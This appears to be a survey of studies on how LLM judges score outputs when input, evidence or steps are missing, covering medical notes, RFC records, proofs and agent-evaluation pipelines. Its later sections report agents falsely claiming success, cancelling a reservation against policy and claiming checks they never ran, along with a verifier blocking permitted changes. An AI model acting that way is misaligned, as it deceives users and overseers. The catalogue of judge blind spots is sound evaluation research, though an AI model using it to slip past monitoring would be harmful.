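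The study covered 26 models, with about 200 items in each test and three runs per judge. The table shows a selection of the results. For models that can reason at length before replying, the figures are for that setting. The bottom row averages all the configurations in the study.

| Judge | Black image | Blank question | Both | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
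| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.959 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.373 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| All configurations | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.547 | 0.516 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored almost as if nothing were missing. Its BD of 0.049 with a black image corresponds to an average fall of about 0.4 points for an answer that originally got 9. Even this may overstate its reaction, because BD counts falls and ignores rises, so random variation between two scorings is enough to push it above zero. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and even LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models' answers, reacted only slightly more. Weakness is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5.1's scores. With the question and the image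 both missing, its score for an answer that originally got 9 would still fall by just 1.6 points on average.

A judge can also notice the problem and dismiss it. In one of the paper's examples, the question requires adding up figures from a financial report, but the researchers had replaced the scan of the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge recognised that the photograph was unrelated, but wrote that the missing report did not affect the task and checked only whether the answer was internally consistent. In another example, a judge given a black image approved a calculation without checking where its numbers came from.

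Reasoning at length usually helped. It raised the black-image figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.539 to 0.680, but the reasoning version of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did worse than the ordinary one. Larger models did not always do better either. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic had a black-image figure of 0.147, lower than the 7-billion version's 0.238.

The judges reacted much more strongly to contradictory input than to missing input. An unrelated question produced an average BD of 0.976, compared with 0.317 for a blank one. One explanation is that an answer often reveals what the question was, so a judge can reconstruct a blank question and grade against its own version. When the question is unrelated, the answer plainly fails to address it. The difference between a black image and an unrelated one was in the same direction but smaller.

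A high BD does not, however, show that a judge handles missing evidence well. The judges had to give a number, and a score of 1 for an answer that may be correct is also an unsupported verdict. To address this, Lee and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment in which judges could reply "N/A", and the overall pattern changed little. A judge could also reasonably treat the black image as the real picture, in which case an answer that describes a bar chart is wrong. Low BD figures are more informative because, under either interpretation of the black image, a judge has no good reason to leave the score where it was.

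### Medical questions with the second half missing

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), the answering models lacked information, and the judges had to decide whether the replies acknowledged this. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection of health questions to chatbots, and deleted roughly the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then replied: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

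Of 50 replies from each model, GPT-5.5 as the judge failed 3 from Claude Opus 4.8, 7 of its own, 8 from Grok 4.3 and 14 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one clear failure, a user wrote only that she wanted a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, was six weeks postpartum, had no thoughts of harm and had good support, and GPT-5.5 gave her a full plan without asking for more information. In a debatable case, a message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and Gemini 3.5 Flash said the question seemed cut off, guessed the rest and answered firmly. The judge failed that reply, though Afrasyab notes that a clinician might accept a conditional answer with safety advice.

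All four models then judged all the replies. GPT-5.5 failed the fewest, 16%, and Grok 4.3 the most, 28%. GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own replies, while the other three judges failed 30% of them on average. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for leniency, a gap of about ten percentage points remained, but with only 50 replies it could be due to chance.

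Human raters were mostly stricter than the LLM judges. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had ruled. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Rater | Replies that failed, of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 (28%) |
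| Clinician G | 15 (30%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 (34%) |
| Afrasyab | 23 (46%) |
| Clinician O | 24 (48%) |

The choice of rater therefore changed the apparent failure rate threefold. Using several judges did not remove the difference, since clinician O failed about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed. But the clinicians also differed from each other, and clinician G failed fewer replies than Grok 4.3 did. Some clinicians may want a chatbot to ask before it advises, while others accept provisional advice with a warning, so there may be no single correct failure rate.

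The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab checked the 33 messages behind the 50 rated replies and found that 14 were still answerable after the cut and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, where medical caution hardly applies. The judges were more lenient, relative to the human majority, on replies to clinical questions with a real gap than on the full set. Afrasyab is the study's sole author, his company funded it, and he supplied one of the three sets of ratings, but the other two came from independent clinicians.

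In a multiple-choice test from the same study, how often models answered depended heavily on what remained after the deletion. Afrasyab removed the patient's case description from 100 exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models still chose a specific answer on 10% to 20% of the questions. On a second set the rate was 86% to 92%, but those questions were short and could mostly be answered on their own, so choosing an answer was often reasonable.

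The study shows that language models sometimes advise a patient as though a broken-off message were complete. The judges, however, had everything they needed: the shortened conversation, the reply and a criterion that already mentioned missing information. When they passed a reply that a clinician failed, they were applying a looser standard to evidence they had. The study doesn't test whether they would have noticed the gap if the criterion hadn't mentioned it.

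### Answers that stop at a length limit

Sometimes the answer being judged is itself cut off. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared how five judges rated feedback that small models had written for dental hygiene students. Among 400 pieces of this feedback, 35 hit a length limit and broke off. Four judges still scored all 35 on each of the seven measures. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, gave no usable score for correctness on three of them and for completeness on five, but DeShong and colleagues attribute its missing scores to technical problems, not to a decision to abstain.

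GPT-6.1 Sol gave the broken-off answers an average completeness score of 0.807, slightly higher than the 0.781 it gave the 365 others. The other four judges scored the broken-off answers lower on average than the others, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so only slightly, with 0.829 against 0.846. DeShong and colleagues count GPT-6.1 Sol's result as a failure because a broken-off answer should not look more complete than a whole one.

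That criticism may be too harsh. In nearly all the broken-off answers, the model had finished its feedback and then produced repeated, unrelated or invented text until it reached the limit. The cut therefore mostly removed this extra text, and the feedback before it may have covered every point that counts towards completeness. The difference is also tiny, and would have disappeared if GPT-6.1 Sol had scored four of the 35 answers one step lower.

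The judges did lower their scores for the junk on other measures. All five gave lower scores for following instructions, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropping from 0.955 to 0.271, and four gave much lower scores for relevance. Granite 4.2 30B barely lowered its relevance score, from 0.992 to 0.979, which is harder to defend for answers that trail off into unrelated text. No dental expert has graded the answers, so there is no independent standard for how much the scores should have dropped.

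Cutting the answer short does not by itself leave these scores unsupported, because the judges had the student's scenario and, for correctness and completeness, a reference answer. A judge that overlooks a missing point has failed to compare two texts it was given, as it does when it overlooks a fact omitted from a clinical note. A judge given a black image, however, has nothing to compare the answer with.

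## Experiments with silent records, omitted facts and missing proof steps

A black image or a broken-off sentence is visible in the packet, but a judge can notice a missing list entry, medical-note fact or proof step only by working out what should have been there.

### A list of replacements with half its entries deleted

Shah and colleagues based their test on RFCs, the numbered documents that set out the internet's technical standards. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher notes this in a public index, where the researchers could find the correct answers. They picked 48 replacements and had four judges review answers to questions about which document specified something on a given date.

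One of the replaced documents is RFC 6312, on using the IPv6 protocol in mobile networks. It appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. An answer that cites RFC 6312 for October 2026 is wrong, and the judge should catch this *fault*. The *date control* is the same answer with a date before RFC 6342 existed, when the answer was correct. A judge that objects to every old document would catch the fault but also flag the date control. In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 32B did almost that, catching 42 of 48 faults and flagging 43 of 48 date controls.

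The *decoy* guards against another shortcut. It cites an RFC that a newer one has amended but not replaced, such as RFC 6810 (updated by RFC 8210). The packet again contains both the older and the newer document, but the older one is still in force, so the answer is correct.

The judge read the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. It replied "pass" or "flag" and chose a reason for each problem from a fixed list. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave the reason that a later document had replaced the cited one, which kept irrelevant complaints out of the count. Without any record, three of the four judges found some problem with 40% to 46% of the correct answers that cited the newer RFC, but they never said that this RFC was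 out of date.

Some packets also included a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple program that looked up the RFC in the record would do the same. Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 of the 48 links at random, so that the lines for the affected documents, such as RFC 6312, read "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same gap. The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught.

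| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults when given the "in force" line than when given the texts alone, and no judge caught a fault with the line that it had missed without it. In most of the misses, including all 23 of Gemini's, the judge passed the answer without complaint. Gemini passed one answer that cited RFC 1142 even though the packet contained a newer document called "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

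The half-deleted record was worse than no record even across all 48 faults. GPT-5.5 caught 33 with it and 46 without it, and Gemini caught 25 and 43. By a rough calculation from these rates, a record with fewer gaps would still raise GPT-5.5's total if it omitted less than about 7% of the replacements, and Gemini's if it omitted less than about 11%. For Claude and Gemma, the limit is roughly a third, because they caught fewer faults from the texts alone.

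A second random deletion, which shared 12 of its 24 links with the first, produced similar drops: from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable for these judges, but its size does not. In the pilot, which used a different set of gaps, Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches. The material was also fairly easy, since 33 of the 48 pairs had nearly identical titles, whereas an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original.

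### What the rewordings changed

The line "no replacement recorded" is true, but it restored few of the lost catches, and chance could explain the small gains. The effect therefore does not require an explicit false statement.

Two other presentations worked much better for three of the judges. One introduced the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the other added a warning that the record omitted some replacements. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude then caught about as many faults as they had from the texts alone, though Claude's improvement was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 catches.

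The false alarms came back too. This table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly flagged as out of date.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record's line about each decoy was correct throughout. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two against each other. The false alarms are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. A judge with evidence that the record has gaps, but not of which lines they affect, should give every line less weight. Some false alarms would then return even if the judge weighed everything perfectly.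 Some of the alarms are also defensible. For example, all four judges flagged the answer citing RFC 6810 when they had only the texts, and RFC 8210 does define a newer version of the same protocol.

The judges had no way to abstain, so Shah and colleagues later added a reason they could select when the record and the texts disagree, or when the judge cannot confirm that the document is current. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini may therefore have detected many of the conflicts it had not reported before, although the new option could itself have prompted it to look for them.

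### When silence is good evidence

A judge that passes the answer citing RFC 6312 because of the record is in effect reasoning that the record lists no replacement, so there was none. To measure how strong this inference is, let m be the share of real replacements that the record lacks, and suppose that it lacks them at random and contains no false entries. A document that nothing has replaced never has an entry, while a replaced document lacks one with probability m. Finding no entry therefore changes the odds that something has replaced the document as follows:

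odds after = odds before × m

Suppose a judge compares the two abstracts and is 90% sure that the newer document replaced the older one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the record is complete (m = 0), the missing entry shows that the older document was not replaced. If the record lacks 5% of replacements, the odds fall to 0.45 to 1, or a probability of about 31%. If it lacks half, as in the experiment, the odds are still 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, and the judge should flag the answer.

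Even a poor record can be enough when there is little reason to suspect a replacement. If the probability of a replacement was 5% before the lookup, finding none in a record that lacks half of all replacements lowers it to about 2.6%. In practice, gaps are rarely random. If recent amendments are the most likely to be missing, m is much higher for a document replaced last month than for one replaced ten years ago.

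The judges in the experiment didn't know m. Their prompt labeled the line an "amendment record lookup" and gave no sign that the record was incomplete. Shah and colleagues accept that trusting it was defensible, which would put much of the blame on whoever supplies an incomplete record without a warning. The warning restored catches for three of the judges, which fits this explanation. The explanation is less convincing for the RFC 1142 case, where the change was explicit in a title in the packet.

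### Medical notes with a fact left out

The judge in the RFC test lacked a piece of evidence, but in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues gave judges all the evidence and removed something from the work under review. That work was a medical note of the kind AI software drafts from the audio of a consultation. According to three published audits the paper cites, omissions make up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

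The researchers used language models to list the facts in each transcript, added any missing facts to the note, and made copies with one deliberate error each. The test set had 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes for comparison. They gave the judge the transcript and one version of the note.

The main experiment compared eight designs, varying the instruction, the answer format and the number of times each question was asked. One instruction told the judge to check that the transcript supported everything in the note. The other told it to check this and also whether anything important was missing. The judge answered with either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, where 7 or below counted as a flag. The researchers asked each question once or eight times, and the table shows the four designs in which they asked once. The paired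 score is the share of cases in which the judge rated the flawed copy below the complete note, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Instruction | Answer | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omitted | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | 0 to 10 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
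| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | 0 to 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Nobody had asked the judges in the top two rows to look for omissions, so their low omission scores aren't really failures, and the bottom two rows are the fairer test. Asking about missing information made the yes-or-no judge flag about four times as many notes with an omission, but also nearly four times as many complete notes. The judge that gave a score passed 95% of the notes with an omission. The best of the eight designs, which combined eight scores, reached a paired score of only 0.634 for omissions. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes.

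Fox and colleagues suggest that judges struggle with omissions because there is no text to check. A judge can look in the transcript for a symptom that the note invented, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for an allergy that was left out. If so, judges should do better when they have a list of facts to look for.

The researchers tried this in two ways. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a further step discards weak entries and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks the note for each fact, and a program flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In the second, an automatic optimiser writes a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. This method also gives the judge more room to reason before it answers.

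The separate checks flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes (3 of 112). The single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both are clear improvements on 8.3% and 6.5%, but even the single prompt passed nearly two thirds of the notes with a missing fact. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

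Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of 131 omissions, an ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.570. With the list, it reached 0.634 in a single run while still giving one overall score. A judge that had to decide on each fact separately reached 0.786. The ordinary judge also reached 0.670 without a list when it had more room to reason, so the tight limits on reasoning in the main experiment explain some of the poor results there.

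Separate checks had a paired score of only 0.661 for added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list.

Both methods nearly always failed to flag notes in which a fact was missing from its usual place but appeared elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. Passing these notes is easier to defend, since the information is still there. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so a doctor who read only the examination findings could miss it.

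The problem is less severe for some models. A Gemini judge that scored support and completeness flagged 19% to 21% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. It had also been allowed to reason more, but it still detected added or altered content much more easily than omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that human reviewers may not find omissions especially hard to catch, as the judges do.

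The rates on 261 real notes from commercial products differed from those on the planted errors. The separate checks flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44% of the others. Some of the flags on the other notes may be correct, because real notes leave out many facts and the earlier review may have missed some omissions.

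### Proofs that skip a rule

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models puzzles made of numbered facts and rules. The models had to write proofs that cited the facts and rules behind each step. One puzzle included this rule:

Rule 5: if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled.

A correct proof derived "Controlled" from "Operational", "Dispensers" and Rule 5. A flawed proof by the model QwQ-32B reached the same conclusion but cited only "Operational" and "Dispensers". Those two statements do not imply the conclusion, because both could be true while "Controlled" is false. Rule 5 excludes that case, so the proof needs to cite it. Prover9, a program that checks logical derivations mechanically, rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it.

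The researchers attribute this to gap-filling. Rule 5 was part of the puzzle, so a judge could combine it with the two statements, arrive at "Controlled" and approve the step because the conclusions matched. The judge would then have checked whether the conclusion is true instead of whether the cited premises prove it. It might also have accepted the step just because it sounded plausible. That would be worse, because the judge would then presumably accept a similar step in a puzzle without such a rule. Deleting Rule 5 and asking again would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

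It also reports no rate of false acceptance, only this one example. The closest figures are for overall agreement with human annotators, who were four of the paper's authors. Three LLM judges agreed with them on 71% to 84% of whole proofs, and a checker that translated each step for Prover9 agreed on about 95%. The judges' errors include rejecting valid proofs. In one such case, the premises were that "ResearchTeam" or "MedicinalPlant" holds and that each implies "not Infected". "Not Infected" therefore follows, but an LLM judge marked the step invalid, perhaps because the step compressed several inferences into one.

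*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* reports that, on a related task, judges passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions that lacked a required calculation and flagged at most 3.3% of intact ones. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3% of the incomplete solutions, while a much smaller Gemma model passed 78.0%. A judge may reasonably pass a solution when it can infer the deleted step, so these rates measure how often judges don't object to a gap, not how often they accept bad reasoning. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented supporting fact but 4.7% of those with a deleted step, a pattern similar to the one in the medical notes.

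With longer proofs, LLM judges can be too lenient or too harsh about missing steps. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level mathematics, found that human graders deduct heavily for broken links and unstated conditions, while LLM judges are too lenient. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an LLM grader that sometimes treated everything after an omitted trivial step as unproven and gave far less credit than a human would. In geometry, where each step depends on many earlier ones, the same grader could ignore one missing step and penalise another severely.

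### Incomplete evidence and incomplete work

In the RFC test, the answer was complete but the evidence was not, and only a complete record would settle the question. In the medical notes and logic puzzles, the evidence was complete and the answer left something out, so more evidence would not have helped. Catch rates from the RFC test therefore can't predict how well a judge will find an omission in a note, or vice versa.

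Both problems can occur together. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, but the recording stops before that point and the note omits the allergy. A judge that compares the transcript with the note will find that they agree and pass the note. Even a perfect list of the facts in the transcript would not help, because the list would also lack the allergy.

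## Case reports from evaluation pipelines that lost part of the input

In the experiments so far, researchers removed the evidence themselves, so they knew what was missing. Software can also remove evidence by accident, and then nobody knows which verdicts to distrust. Xia and colleagues give the fullest account of this, from the pipeline described earlier, in which the judge never received the agents' tool calls.

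### Fifty-three blank steps

The pipeline was built to test whether a judge flags an agent's mistakes more often when it can also read what happened afterwards. It used 30 recorded runs from a public benchmark that labels each step of a run as correct, neutral or wrong. From each run, the researchers took two steps in which the agent called a tool. The *error step* began a stretch labelled wrong, and the *correct step* was the nearest earlier tool-call step labelled correct.

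The judge saw each step in a short packet, which ended at that step, and in a full packet, which continued to the end of the run. It had to say whether the step was incorrect or counterproductive for the user's task, and could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot_decide".

The program that converted the runs to text dropped the agent's tool calls but kept the tools' results. As a result, 26 of the 30 error steps and 27 of the 30 correct steps reached the judge with no content, and the other seven had some text but no calls. The judge's input could therefore include the result of a database search with no sign that the agent had run one.

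Every packet still matched its recorded checksum, or hash. Xia and colleagues then built a second set of packets with the calls restored, and two separately written programs checked the source records and both sets against ten requirements. Both programs reported no problems. The researchers had kept the blank packets on purpose, for comparison, so this result alone doesn't show that the checkers were faulty. Other tests did reveal flaws. When the researchers planted a tool result with no matching call in a source record, neither program reported it. One program also "verified" a hash by computing it twice from the same text, so the check could not fail. In a separate trial, a packet from a failed build passed through the later stages to the point where a judge would have read it.

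### Verdicts on steps that the judge could not see

Five judges read each packet twice, and Xia and colleagues counted an error flag only if both of a judge's answers were "yes". The table shows the flags on blank steps in the short packets.

| Judge | Blank error steps flagged, of 26 | Blank correct steps flagged, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 (77%) | 13 (48%) |
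| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 (77%) | 22 (81%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 (27%) | 7 (26%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 19 (73%) | 17 (63%) |

Claude Opus 5 abstained both times on all 26 blank error steps and at least once on each of the 27 blank correct steps. It never abstained on the same steps when the calls were restored, so the missing calls evidently caused the abstentions. The other four judges abstained less consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained at least once on 17 of the 30 error steps, and the remaining three did so on 3 to 6 of them. The table probably understates the number of unsupported verdicts, because a "no" on a blank step is also unsupported.

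Claude Opus 5 opened each packet as a file in a fresh session, while the other four models received the text in their prompts. The prompt wrapper, reasoning settings and date also differed, so the result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is more careful than the others.

One could object that a blank step is an error. An agent that sends an empty message midway through a customer's request has done nothing useful, and the question explicitly covered counterproductive steps. On this view, "yes" is the correct answer for the packet, and only the pipeline is at fault.

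The objection has some force, especially for correct steps near the start of a run, where the judge may have had no hint that anything was missing. The verdicts on error steps are harder to excuse, because each error step came after the correct step from the same run, so its packet held at least one tool result that no visible call had produced. A careful reader should have suspected that the record was incomplete, and the judge had the option to answer "cannot_decide".

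The judges didn't apply the rule consistently either. If blank steps were errors, they should have flagged nearly all 53, but only GPT-5.6 Luna came close, with 42. Most judges also flagged fewer of the 30 correct steps once they could see the calls. GPT-5.6 Luna's flags fell from 23 to 7, Qwen's from 17 to 7 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 15 to 9, though Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 7 to 9. So even if a "yes" correctly described the packet, it was often wrong about the agent.

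Someone who looked only at the error steps could easily have missed all this. In the short packets, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 22 of the 30 error steps when the calls were missing and 19 when they were included, so it seemed slightly better at finding mistakes without the calls, even though it couldn't see the mistakes themselves.

*trajectory-judge* shows the same illusion in a setting where the right answers are certain. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, so every faulty run had a clean twin. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the customer's request and that reply received identical text for both twins. Under these conditions, a Qwen 2.5 judge with 14 billion parameters flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type. It gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs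 where it judged both, so its flags did not reflect any detection of the faults. Overall, it flagged 33 of 100 clean runs.

When the same model saw the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction accounted for part of this result. When the judge saw the steps but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher for these faults than for their clean counterparts, instead of 100.

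### How honest abstentions distorted a result

The missing calls also changed the answer to the question that the pipeline was meant to settle. These are Claude Opus 5's error flags.

| Packets | Error steps, short → full | Correct steps, short → full |
|---|---|---|
| Calls missing | 2 → 17 of 30 | 0 → 2 of 30 |
| Calls restored | 20 → 22 of 30 | 2 → 2 of 30 |

A judge might simply complain more when it has more to read, so the pipeline subtracted the change on correct steps from the change on error steps:

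contrast = (full − short, error steps) − (full − short, correct steps)

With the calls restored, the contrast was (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2. This is compatible with no effect, since its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.21 per run. With the calls missing, the contrast was (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13, which looks like strong evidence that reading on helps a judge recognise mistakes. Restoring the calls reduced the contrast by 11, or 0.37 per run (95% interval 0.17 to 0.53).

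The false effect arose because the pipeline counted only flags, so it treated "cannot_decide" the same as "no". Claude Opus 5 raised only two flags in the short packets, so it appeared to have found nothing wrong with 28 error steps, but it had declined to judge 26 of them. The full packets included the results of the hidden calls and the rest of the conversation, which often gave it enough information to judge. Of its 17 flags on error steps in the full packets, 14 were on steps it had previously declined to judge. The difference between the short and full packets therefore mostly measured how much of the lost information the judge could recover from later messages.

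The four judges that guessed produced a smaller false effect. In the order of the first table, their contrasts were 0, 5, 4 and −1 with the calls missing, and 5, 3, 0 and 0 with the calls restored. Their contrasts stayed small because they had already flagged many blank steps in the short packets, both right and wrong ones, so the smaller effect is not a reason to prefer guessing. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the missing calls may have hidden a small real effect, although a contrast of 5 in 30 runs could easily be chance.

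Xia and colleagues recommend reporting abstentions separately, among other controls, which would have made the problem hard to miss. Abstentions on all 26 blank steps are a clear sign that something is wrong with the packets, even though "cannot_decide" doesn't identify the cause.

### A shortened transcript that made little difference

Lost input isn't always the main reason a judge is wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and can change the company's database. GPT-4.1 mini then read each transcript and graded it pass or fail.

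The program that prepared the transcripts kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript was still longer than 12,000 characters, the program replaced the middle with a marker, but the prompt told the judge that it was seeing the full transcript. Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations, 57 of which were over the limit.

Im then had the judge read all 120 transcripts in full. Only 8 verdicts changed, 5 from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. A few of these changes may be due to chance, since the judge gave different verdicts on two readings of the same transcript about 2% of the time.

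The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The figures come from a sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Passing every conversation | 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, shortened transcript | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript | 60.4% |
| The benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% |

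The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct solution, which a deployed service wouldn't have. The judge did far worse than this scoring with either version of the transcript, and barely better than a rule that passes everything.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made. In one, it cancelled an airline reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 when given the shortened transcripts and 10 when given the full ones.

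The judge did lack the company's policy, without which it's hard to know that a cancellation is forbidden. But when Im supplied the policy together with the full transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect, compared with 11 without it. The policy made the stronger judge harsher but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

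*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* supports this with other judges on the same benchmark, testing whether they could distinguish conversations in which the agent falsely claimed success from real successes. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 when it read the whole conversation and 0.632 when it also had the correct task specification. It scored 0.640, the highest of any judge, when the researcher removed the agent's closing message. The paper attributes this to confident closing messages misleading judges, in which case showing judges less can help.

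Im's result doesn't mean that cuts are harmless, because these cuts kept the beginning and end of every conversation and the first part of each tool result. The judge was also weak to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall than a better judge's would have. It had no option to abstain, so the study can't show whether it detected the missing text.

### Cuts that changed a decision

In another part of Im's system, missing text did affect the outcome. In some conversations, a verifier, also GPT-4.1 mini, checked each proposed database change against the policy before it took effect. The verifier read a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it included only the last 8 messages.

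In one conversation, a shop customer asked for a permitted change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest left it out. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the order's pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation". The system then blocked the change and ended the conversation. In a second case, the shorter digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected the request three times, twice because it classed the customer as unauthenticated, and the agent gave up. The judge that read the transcripts afterwards passed both conversations, although neither customer got the requested change.

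The verifier's reasons were true of the digest but not of the conversation. Refusing a change when the evidence for it is missing is usually sensible, and it did harm here only because the digest had dropped evidence that existed. The verifier and the judge ran on the same model, but the verifier rejected too much and the judge passed too much, possibly because they were asked different questions. The verifier had to find that certain conditions were met, whereas the judge had to form an overall impression of the conversation.

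Such cuts were common. In the shop conversations, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline conversations. But Im confirmed the mechanism only in the traced conversations and did not measure how many other rejections it caused.

An audit found that the program had also cut off tool results in the packets for the two human annotators. Im fixed this before the labelling began. Otherwise the human labels, which the study used as the standard for everything else, would have been based on incomplete material.

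These cases show that a pipeline can lose evidence and keep producing verdicts in the normal format, without alerting whoever reads the results. We can't tell from them how common this is. Xia and colleagues chose their pipeline because they already knew about the missing calls, and their 30 runs came from only 22 different user requests. Im examined individual conversations to explain why the checks seemed to make results worse in the shop. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample of pipelines, including those that seem to work, and neither study has one.

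### Judges that cannot see the database

Even with a complete transcript, most judges can't check the database or the other systems that the agent worked with.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a page existed in a simulated company's internal documentation. The agent answered that it did not, and named a colleague who had supposedly created the relevant page instead. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Two judges saw the question and the agent's written answer, but no record of its searches. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 0.85.

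The judge, Kimi-K2.6, praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the documentation system), although it had no way to verify this. It may have been repeating a claim from the agent's answer, in which case it mistook the claim for evidence but didn't invent anything.

Flynt suggests that this kind of failure is common, but one worked example can't establish that. The study generated 96 questions but reports judge scores for only this one. Flynt also chose it to demonstrate a tool meant to replace LLM judges.

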